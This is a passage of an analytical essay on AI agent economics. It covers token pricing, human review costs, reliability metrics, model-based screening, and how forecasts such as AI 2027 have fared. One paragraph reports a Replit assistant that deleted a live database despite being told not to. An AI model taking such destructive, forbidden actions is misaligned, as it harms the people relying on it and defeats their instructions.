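| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | 1.11% | 13 times |

The last column extrapolates each rate far beyond the price differences it was estimated from. It shows how much the estimates disagree, and we should not read it as a forecast of what a general price cut would do.

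Comparing use across models mixes up the effects of price and quality. Suppose a weak model costs $1 per million tokens, a strong one costs $10, and both process the same amount of text. Price would seem to make no difference, but if the strong model's price fell to $5, its use might double.

Anthropic's estimate has a different weakness. Its customers all pay from the same price list, so one task costs more than another mainly because it uses more tokens. The estimate therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a lower price per token.

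The comparison of hosts probably overstates the effect of a general price cut, because a customer can move to a cheaper host without using more tokens overall. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts partly by price, so some of the response is automatic. Demirer and colleagues expect the short-run response of total use to be much smaller than their figure. The response could be larger over several years, because firms take time to decide whether and how to use models. Usage data also omits tasks that nobody attempts at today's prices.

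OpenRouter's traffic grew from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion in 2025, but the average price customers paid per token stayed about level. Customers mostly chose better models over cheaper tokens, though not always the best model. At the end of 2025, about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less on an index where the top score was above 0.7.

Buyers also paid for things that test scores don't capture. At the same measured ability, open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones but handled only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index used to measure ability may miss real differences, or that buyers worry about privacy, reputation and customer support.

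### The costs that remain

Suppose an agent drafts a report for $10, a person reviews it for $40, and there is a 30% chance that the draft needs $100 of rework. The expected cost is $10 + $40 + 0.3 × $100 = $80.

| Change | Inference | Review | Expected rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $40 | $30 | $80 |
| Inference ten times cheaper | $1 | $40 | $30 | $71 |
| Free inference | $0 | $40 | $30 | $70 |
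| Chance of rework halved | $10 | $40 | $15 | $65 |
| Review cost halved | $10 | $20 | $30 | $60 |

In this example, halving the cost of review saves more than twice as much as a tenfold cut in the price of inference. The gap between review and inference costs can be even wider in real work. On GDPval, a review cost more than 100 times as much as an attempt by GPT-5. But a cheaper review helps only if it still catches the faults. If a hasty review let problems grow and raised the chance of rework from 30% to 50%, the $20 saved on review would be lost.

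These proportions could explain why business use responds so weakly to token prices. Inference is an eighth of the $80 total, so a 1% cut in token prices lowers the total by only 0.125%. If customers bought 2.3% more work for every 1% off the total, they would buy about 0.29% more, which matches Anthropic's figure. The numbers in the example are invented, so the match is not evidence that this is the cause. But the example shows that customers can respond strongly to total cost even when they respond weakly to token prices.

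Cheap inference saves much more when the owner uses it to reduce the other costs. Suppose three automated reviews, each costing as much as the original run, would halve the chance of rework. At the old price, they would add $30 and save $15, so they would not be worth buying. At a tenth of the price, they would add only $3 and still save $15, reducing the total from $71 to $59.

### Is reliability improving as fast as accuracy?

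How much review an agent needs depends on how it fails as well as how often. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks whose answer keys earlier work had verified. Agents attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

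One of their twelve measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of its runs, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36, while one that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. Both are 80% accurate, but the owner of the consistent agent can find out which tasks not to give it.

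In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Most agents handled broken tools well. Rewording the instructions did more harm, reducing the worst-affected agent's accuracy by about 24%. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

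Reliability scores rose less than accuracy partly because they started high and had less room to rise. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, the error rate fell by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still lagged by this measure, but by much less than in the raw scores. The study used only one agent program per benchmark and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

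In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that how an agent fails will still matter when failures are rare, because autonomous work with high stakes needs accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. A company that processes 1,000 refunds a day would make ten mistakes a day at 99% accuracy and one every hundred days at 99.999%. The researchers don't expect reliability to keep rising in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in about three years, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

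Some failures do far more harm than forcing someone to redo the work. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to. They argue that coding assistants spread widely despite such weaknesses because a programmer usually reviews the output before it takes effect.

Cheap calls can fix some inconsistency. Suppose an agent correctly approves a refund in 60% of runs and wrongly refuses it in the rest. A majority vote among five runs would be right 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 runs about 98% of the time. Those 101 runs would cost $101 at $1 each, but only about ten cents at a tenth of a cent each. The agent would have to vote before acting, since it can't take back refunds that individual runs have already issued. Voting also doesn't help with tasks the agent always gets wrong.

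### Can models do the reviewing?

If human review is the largest cost, the obvious solution is to have models check other models. Kirgis (2025) reported that agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could double-check a candidate solution, though tasks that are easy to check may also be easier to do.

A reviewer has to tell good work from bad, and Rabanser and colleagues measured a similar ability by asking agents after each task how confident they were. Their discrimination score is the chance that an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent had one of the lowest scores, at 0.54. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

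Agents have become better at estimating their overall success rate. That helps an owner decide whether to use an agent for a kind of work, but not which of its results to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every result and succeeds 80% of the time estimates its success rate perfectly, but its reports don't help a reviewer find the 20% that are wrong.

Suppose a model with the best of these scores reviews the drafts in the earlier example. It flags 70% of faulty drafts and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, which gives a discrimination score of 0.75 if ties count as half. Of 100 drafts, 30 are faulty. The model flags 21 of those and 14 sound ones, so a person reviews 35 drafts instead of 100, and nine faulty drafts get through.

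Let *L* be the loss from a fault that nobody catches. If a run and an automated review each cost $1, the cost per draft is 2 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.21 × 100 + 0.09*L*, or $37 + 0.09*L*. If a person reviews everything and catches every fault, it is $71. With no review at all, it is $1 + 0.3*L*. Screening by a model is the cheapest of the three when *L* is between $171 and $378. Below that range review isn't worth paying for, and above it a person should read every draft. The range changes with the price and the quality of the reviewer:

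| Faulty drafts the model flags | Price of a run or a review | Losses for which screening is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $10 | $214 to $278 |
| 70% | $1 | $171 to $378 |
| 90% | $10 | $198 to $553 |
| 90% | $1 | $164 to $853 |

A tenfold price cut makes the range of work for which automated review is useful about three times as wide. A better reviewer at the old price widens it more. None of these reviewers can replace the person for work where an uncaught mistake could cost thousands of dollars.

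The tracker's scores come from agents rating their own work, and a separate model might judge that work more accurately. In AISI's pilot, a model chose well among several answers on some benchmarks, but the models in Epoch AI's test favoured their own output over better work by people. A reviewer may also share the misunderstanding that caused an error, especially if it runs on the same model and has the same instructions.

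Some users have already cut back their involvement. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. About two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task. The data doesn't show whether the articles were equally good.

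### Missing context

An agent can do everything in its brief correctly and still produce something useless because the brief left out something important. Anthropic's 2025 report gives the example of a sales strategy for an important client. Some of the information is in a customer database, but some is known only to the people who deal with the client. A programming task is easier in this respect because the agent can usually read all the code.

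Anthropic looked for signs of this problem in the length of prompts and responses. Customers pay for input, so they have a reason to send no more than the task needs. Across tasks, 1% more input came with 0.38% more output, so ten times as much input came with about 2.4 times as much output. Anthropic treats output length as a rough measure of complexity and infers that complex tasks need disproportionately more context. In a note, it mentions another explanation, that some models perform worse with very long inputs. Output length is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a hard question can have a one-word answer.

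Longer context windows and cheap caching let an agent reread a company's documents for a few cents, but they only help with information that someone has already written down. To learn the rest, an agent could interview the sales staff about a client, though their time costs far more than the tokens. Anthropic suggests that firms may have to reorganise how they store information before they can automate complex work. That could take years, and lower token prices would do little to reduce its cost.

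### Learning on the job

Models don't pick up context over their first few months of work as a new employee does, according to *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, had spent more than 100 hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these short, language-only tasks. He still hired people for the work because his editors notice what the audience responds to and improve, whereas a model starts every session with the same abilities.

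Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Cheaper calls would allow more attempts, but each attempt would still start with only the notes from earlier ones.

Better memory is the usual proposed solution, but agents would still have to know which details will matter later. The price of storing more text is a minor obstacle by comparison. Agents can already keep a record of earlier work, and within a single task this can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Patel accepts that models become more useful during a session, once they have seen his corrections, but he doubts that a text summary can preserve what they picked up, particularly outside software. Even in software, he found that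 Claude Code would undo an improvement after compacting its history, because the summary had left out the reason for making it.

AI companies can also train models on more kinds of task, so the models have less to learn on the job. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that it would be fairly easy to collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them, even if progress in AI otherwise stopped. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel objects that people don't need to practice with every program they might use. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn for themselves, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

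That seems too strong, because training on many tasks could be worth its cost for years before anything replaces it. Agents' gains on the Remote Labor Index show that they can improve quickly on varied projects without learning on the job. But the index excludes work with clients and teams, where an employee's accumulated knowledge would help most.

In a comment on Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt disputes that models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. He writes that people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. He sees two differences of degree: models are worse at judging their own results, and they learn less from each example. He thinks ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a user's own examples) would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company offers it as an easy feature.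 Another commenter, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, imagines developers retraining a model every week, and eventually every day, on data from its work.

Cheap inference would help with this kind of learning, since a model that needs many more examples than a person does could get them by practising on thousands of variations of a task. The model would still need a way to tell which attempts were good. Review would therefore remain a problem, because an agent that misjudged its own work would learn the wrong lessons from it.

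Greenblatt also thought something other than learning limited agents on most useful tasks. In mid-2025 they could not match a programmer who had three hours, which he attributed to confusion and poor planning. The best agents now finish about half of the week-long tasks in METR's tests, so much of that weakness has disappeared without agents learning on the job as humans do. Patel also expected learning to improve gradually. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site that companies would probably release early versions of such learning within a year, but reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

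### Waiting for results

Some work is limited by how long it takes to find out whether it succeeded. In a mild example from Patel, an agent being trained to use a computer may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly. Developers can shorten the wait by running thousands of practice sessions at once, which cheaper calls make more affordable because the sessions consist largely of inference. Models can also build imitation websites and programs for agents to practise on. Patel suspects that this will be harder than it sounds, because it took two years to get from GPT-4 to the first reasoning model even though the training method looks simple in hindsight.

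Parallel runs are less useful when the feedback comes from customers, patients or a factory. Suppose a company wants its agent to improve a sales email that 2% of people answer. The agent has to send each version to about 14,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5% at the usual standard of statistical significance. It can write a hundred versions for a few cents, but testing them all fully would take 1.4 million recipients. If replies take a week to come in and the agent needs 20 rounds of testing, the project lasts 20 weeks whatever the price of a call.

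A model could screen the hundred versions first and send out only the five it rates highest. That would cut the test to 70,000 people, and cheap calls would make the screening almost free. But the best email may be among the 95 that the model rejected, and the company would find out only by testing some of those too.

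## What did forecasters expect from cheap calls, and how have they fared?

Few of the best-known forecasts about agents are based on falling prices. Most forecasters expected agents to take on more kinds of work because models would improve, and treated cost as a possible cause of delay. Their dated predictions about technical ability have mostly come close, though some overestimated the pace of progress and at least one greatly underestimated it. Their predictions about effects on work are harder to judge, because they are vague or not yet due.

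### Kokotajlo's "bureaucracies"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI's future in which developers build "prompt programming bureaucracies". These programs combine many model calls, much as an office divides work among its staff. If a user asks an assistant to buy a USB stick, a small bureaucracy searches the web, compares prices and places the order. A larger one interprets the request and selects which smaller ones to run.

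| Year | Kokotajlo's story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The first bureaucracies appear but are not very useful | Agents became popular in spring 2023, and most users soon gave up on them |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves but get distracted, and nobody trains a much bigger model | AutoGPT already had this problem in 2023, and companies did train some bigger models |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models and coding agents spread |
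| 2026 | Assistants perform "various serious economic tasks" | Agents finish large software projects and some work in other fields |

Kokotajlo expected training to get cheaper but did not forecast the price of a call. By 2025, better methods would have cut the computation needed tenfold since 2020, and better hardware would have cut the price of computation tenfold. A billion-dollar model would then cost $10 million, a 2.5-fold fall each year. In the story, he attributed agents' success to "bigger and more advanced models" and to training that rewarded a whole bureaucracy for completing a task, rather than to these savings.

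In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about how his forecast had fared. Kokotajlo said that the bureaucracies he had predicted were basically what people now call agent frameworks, but that he had been wrong about how developers would train them. He had expected developers to use games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A program can check many of the answers to these problems, so his error supports the view that agents will do best where checking is easy.

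Kokotajlo's clearest mistake about price also involved games. He had imagined assistants that would play video games with their users, and he told Collier that he had overlooked the cost of processing the images. If an agent looks at two images a second and each takes 1,000 tokens, an hour of play uses 7.2 million tokens. That costs $57.60 on Claude Fable 5.2 and 72 cents on Haiku 5.5, not counting output or reread history. Cheap calls could make such a companion affordable if a small model plays well enough.

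In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change society slowly, called Kokotajlo's technical predictions "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They were less impressed by his predictions about society. He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories by 2026, and he accepts that he basically got this wrong. Nobody can properly score his main claim about the range of tasks, because he did not list the "serious economic tasks" or say how often assistants would complete them.

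### Sequoia's three obstacles

The excitement over AutoGPT in 2023 produced few testable forecasts. Sequoia Capital reported that agents might prove a lasting shift in computing or just one moment among many, depending on whom you asked, and no outcome could contradict both views. Sequoia's list of obstacles is more useful because we can check what became of each one.

Cost was one of three obstacles for agents. Sequoia Capital thought OpenAI's price per call was already fairly low, but warned that agent loops make many repetitive calls and that companies running their own models might face quite different costs. The other two obstacles were a failure to learn from earlier attempts and poor execution, as agents got stuck repeating a task or invented steps.

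The price of a call has since fallen steeply, by a factor of 200 if a small model is good enough. Execution has improved even more. On METR's tests, the first version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week, nearly 700 times as long. Making GPT-4 cheaper would not have produced this gain. Learning has improved least. Agents can keep notes, but Patel's complaint that they do not get better at a job over months still applies to most of them.

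Sequoia Capital also wanted the next generation of agents to use as little computing as possible. Newer models often finish a task with fewer tokens, though agents still tend to underestimate what a task will cost. Another hope was that agents would hire specialised agents and pay them for each result. Carlini's compiler project instead used 16 copies of one general model. We can't call that hope wrong, because this is only one project and the hope came with no date.

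### AI 2027

In AI 2027, another detailed scenario, which Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, a leading AI company starts to deploy superhuman coders in March 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper. The definition therefore includes low cost, but the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive relied heavily on METR's time horizons.

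In the scenario, the company concentrates on models that speed up AI research, and coding is the first part they automate. Faster research then produces better models, which become superintelligent within 2027. If this happened, agents would become general without anyone first making cheap agent loops work in bookkeeping or sales. Cheap calls would help by letting the company run more agents, but the models themselves would still have to improve.

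For mid-2025, the authors predicted that agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they judged this broadly accurate. Their numerical predictions had mixed results:

| Prediction | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
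| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they estimated that progress on these and other measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, they moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Later in 2026, they raised the 65% estimate to between 70% and 90%.

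The authors have also moved their forecasts, first later and then earlier. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had slipped to late 2029 by January 2026, and his co-author Eli Lifland's had slipped to early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then made Kokotajlo's date earlier, mid-2028, and moved Lifland's by a similar amount. The update defines the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The main reasons for the earlier dates, neither of which concerned price, were that time horizons were doubling every four months, faster than the authors had assumed, and that Claude Opus 4.6 and other coding agents had impressed them.

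FutureSearch's forecasters helped with the original timeline but expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. They moved their date by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

By mid-2026, the AI 2027 forecasters trusted time horizons less, because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation. They gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 at the milestone, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the milestone in spring 2028. The estimate of current uplift is the least well supported of these numbers, since it rests largely on surveys and small studies.

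The forecast of superhuman coders is not due until March 2027, but a related one is nearly due. The AI Futures Project calculated that progress at the scenario's pace would give an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeds only about half the time on one-week tasks, so its 80% time horizon must be shorter than one week.

The authors presented the year in the title, 2027, as one plausible date, so missing it would not refute their actual forecast. *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they explained in a January 2026 post that they had never been confident of human-level AI in 2027.

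### AI as Normal Technology

Also in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, made the best-known case for gradual change. They use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but did not act as independent, superintelligent beings. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

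Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) depends little on price or model quality. They divide much office work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI shrinks execution, but they argue that better models alone will not automate the other two parts.

Suppose a programmer spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest agreeing on requirements, checking the result and getting it into use. If an agent cuts the writing from 20 hours to one, the week's work takes 21 hours. Making the agent free and instant saves only one more hour. The other 20 hours of work remain, so the programmer can at most double their output. This limit no longer holds if agents learn to do the other work too, or if companies can drop parts of it.

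In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that there was already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause massive layoffs once it reaches some level of ability. They chose to examine software because AI is furthest along there and faces few regulatory barriers. The absence of mass layoffs is evidence against a sudden effect at the ability models had by then, but it is weaker evidence about models that can finish a week of work, which arrived months later.

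Narayanan and Kapoor have also questioned reports of very cheap projects. In May 2026, they and three co-authors asked whether Google's agents had built an operating system for $916, and stressed the importance of independent evaluation. A low model bill may not reflect human work, failed attempts or faults in the finished product.

The forecast spans decades, so two years of results can't show whether it is right. It is also compatible with very large effects, as long as they arrive slowly. Early evidence of slow adoption fits the forecast, but it would also fit one in which adoption takes only five years.

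### When will agents finish a month of work?

A February 2026 estimate of agent economics put the 50% time horizon at five hours and assumed that it would keep doubling every seven months. A working month is about 160 hours, which is five doublings, or 35 months, away. Agents would therefore have even odds of finishing a month-long plan in January 2029, a date calculated without using the price of a call.

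The estimate already looks too slow. It implied a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in November 2027, but METR reported a horizon of about that length in November 2026. Two more doublings would bring the horizon to a working month. That would happen in about June 2027 if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, or in January 2028 if doubling slowed to every seven months. The estimate's starting point was probably too low as well, since METR later estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released.

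The estimate's argument about cost has held up better. If the failure rate falls somewhat during a task (a κ of 0.7), as the estimate assumed, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes a month-long task 16% of the time and needs 6.2 attempts on average. If reviewing each attempt takes a person 20% of the time needed to do the task by hand, review takes 32 hours per attempt and about 200 hours in all. Doing the task by hand would take only 160 hours, so the agent would not be worth using even if calls were free.

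On a week-long task, the same agent needs two attempts and 16 hours of review, which saves much of a 40-hour week. The estimate therefore implied that agents would first become worthwhile where a program can check their work, such as code with tests, formal proofs and trading strategies that a firm can test on past prices. The large software and proof projects of 2026 fit this prediction.

### Is practical use falling further behind?

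Ord's forecast of December 2025 depends most directly on price. He predicted that practical use would fall increasingly far behind METR's time horizons as new records became more expensive. He noted that over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of times a model runs on each task had grown about 100,000-fold, so each task used 400 million times as much computation, before any gains in efficiency. Over the same period, horizons had grown a few thousand-fold, from a few seconds to a few hours. The cost of having a model do an hour of human work would therefore have risen unless hardware and software savings reached roughly 100,000-fold.

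There is no agreed measure of the horizon of practical use, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate. Agents' success rate on its researchers' four-to-eight-hour assignments rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If we treat these assignments as six-hour tasks and apply the half-life model, the practical horizon rose from about two hours to four. METR's measured horizons for the best models rose from about 12 hours to 40 over a similar period. The measured horizon was therefore about six times the practical one in the spring and ten times in the autumn.

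That matches the direction of Ord's forecast, but the evidence is weak. METR's 12-hour figure is so uncertain that the gap may not have widened. Cost is also unlikely to explain a gap at OpenAI, where researchers already use agents heavily. Their research assignments may be messier than METR's tasks. Practical use could then fall behind as Ord expects, but for a reason other than cost, and cheaper calls would do little to close the gap.

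### Will cheap models catch up with the best ones?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that people who can't afford the best models would eventually get about the same performance from low-budget ones, because adding computation brings diminishing returns. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that this depends on how we measure performance.

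Suppose two developers start with the same training computation, *C*₀. Better hardware and methods multiply what a fixed budget can buy by *a* each year. One developer also raises spending, so its computation grows by a larger factor, *b*. If *P*(*C*) is the performance that computation *C* achieves, the gap after *t* years is

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the limit. If a measure has no upper limit and its growth is reasonably regular, it is mighty unless it grows more slowly than log(log *C*).

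The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose both start with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step. The cheap model's error rate halves every year, while the best model's falls to a quarter:

| Time | Cheap model, 100-step task | Best model, 100-step task | Cheap model, 50% horizon | Best model, 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37% | 37% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
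| 1 year | 61% | 78% | 138 steps | 277 steps |
| 3 years | 88% | 98% | 554 steps | 4,436 steps |
| 5 years | 97% | 99.9% | 2,218 steps | 71,000 steps |

After five years, the models are only three points apart on the 100-step task, but the best one has a horizon 32 times as long. A company would have little reason to pay for the best model to do many 100-step tasks, but would still need it to take on longer and longer projects. Similarly, any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion at chess, even though stronger programs keep appearing.

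Fogelson and colleagues also apply the idea to two users whose models had the same training but whose token budgets grow at different rates. Coverage from repeated attempts can't exceed 100%, so the user with the smaller budget eventually catches up. Time horizon has no such limit in theory, but extra tokens have so far brought sharply diminishing returns for any one model. Falling prices should therefore help people with small budgets get most of what a given model can do. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens if the user with the larger budget spends it on more tasks instead of more tokens per task.

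These results don't include dates, so events in 2026 can't confirm or refute them. Even on a measure where the gap eventually closes, it can widen for years first. The argument also depends on better hardware and methods reaching everyone, which would happen more slowly if leading companies kept their discoveries secret. And where only the best entry wins, as in bidding for a contract, a tiny lead may be worth as much as a large one.

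### What would count against each forecast?

The forecasters have not all said what would change their minds, but their reasoning implies some tests:

| Forecast | What it mainly depends on | When we can score it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Better models | From March 2027 | Coding uplift levels off far below 20 |
| AI as Normal Technology | How fast organisations change | Over decades | Mass layoffs soon after a jump in ability |
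| Month-long plans in January 2029 | Longer time horizons | As soon as agents have a 160-hour horizon | Agents reach it a year or more early |
| Ord's growing lag | Cost relative to wages | When someone measures practical use over several years | The best models get cheaper per hour of human work as horizons grow |

The AI Futures Project planned to watch uplift, revenue, time horizons and other benchmarks, but warned that these would probably not show by the end of 2026 whether the rapid phase would begin in 2027. Many observations fit both AI 2027 and the gradual view. For example, if programmers give most of the coding to agents but still decide what to build, that could be an early sign of either.

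AI research is a better test, because the AI 2027 forecast depends on agents moving from writing code to running open-ended research within a few years. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from two case studies that agents could not yet do such research. If agents began to choose good research questions and produce useful results without much human help, that would remove one of the strongest current objections to AI 2027. If they kept getting better at coding for several more years but still needed people to guide their research, the gradual view would look much stronger.
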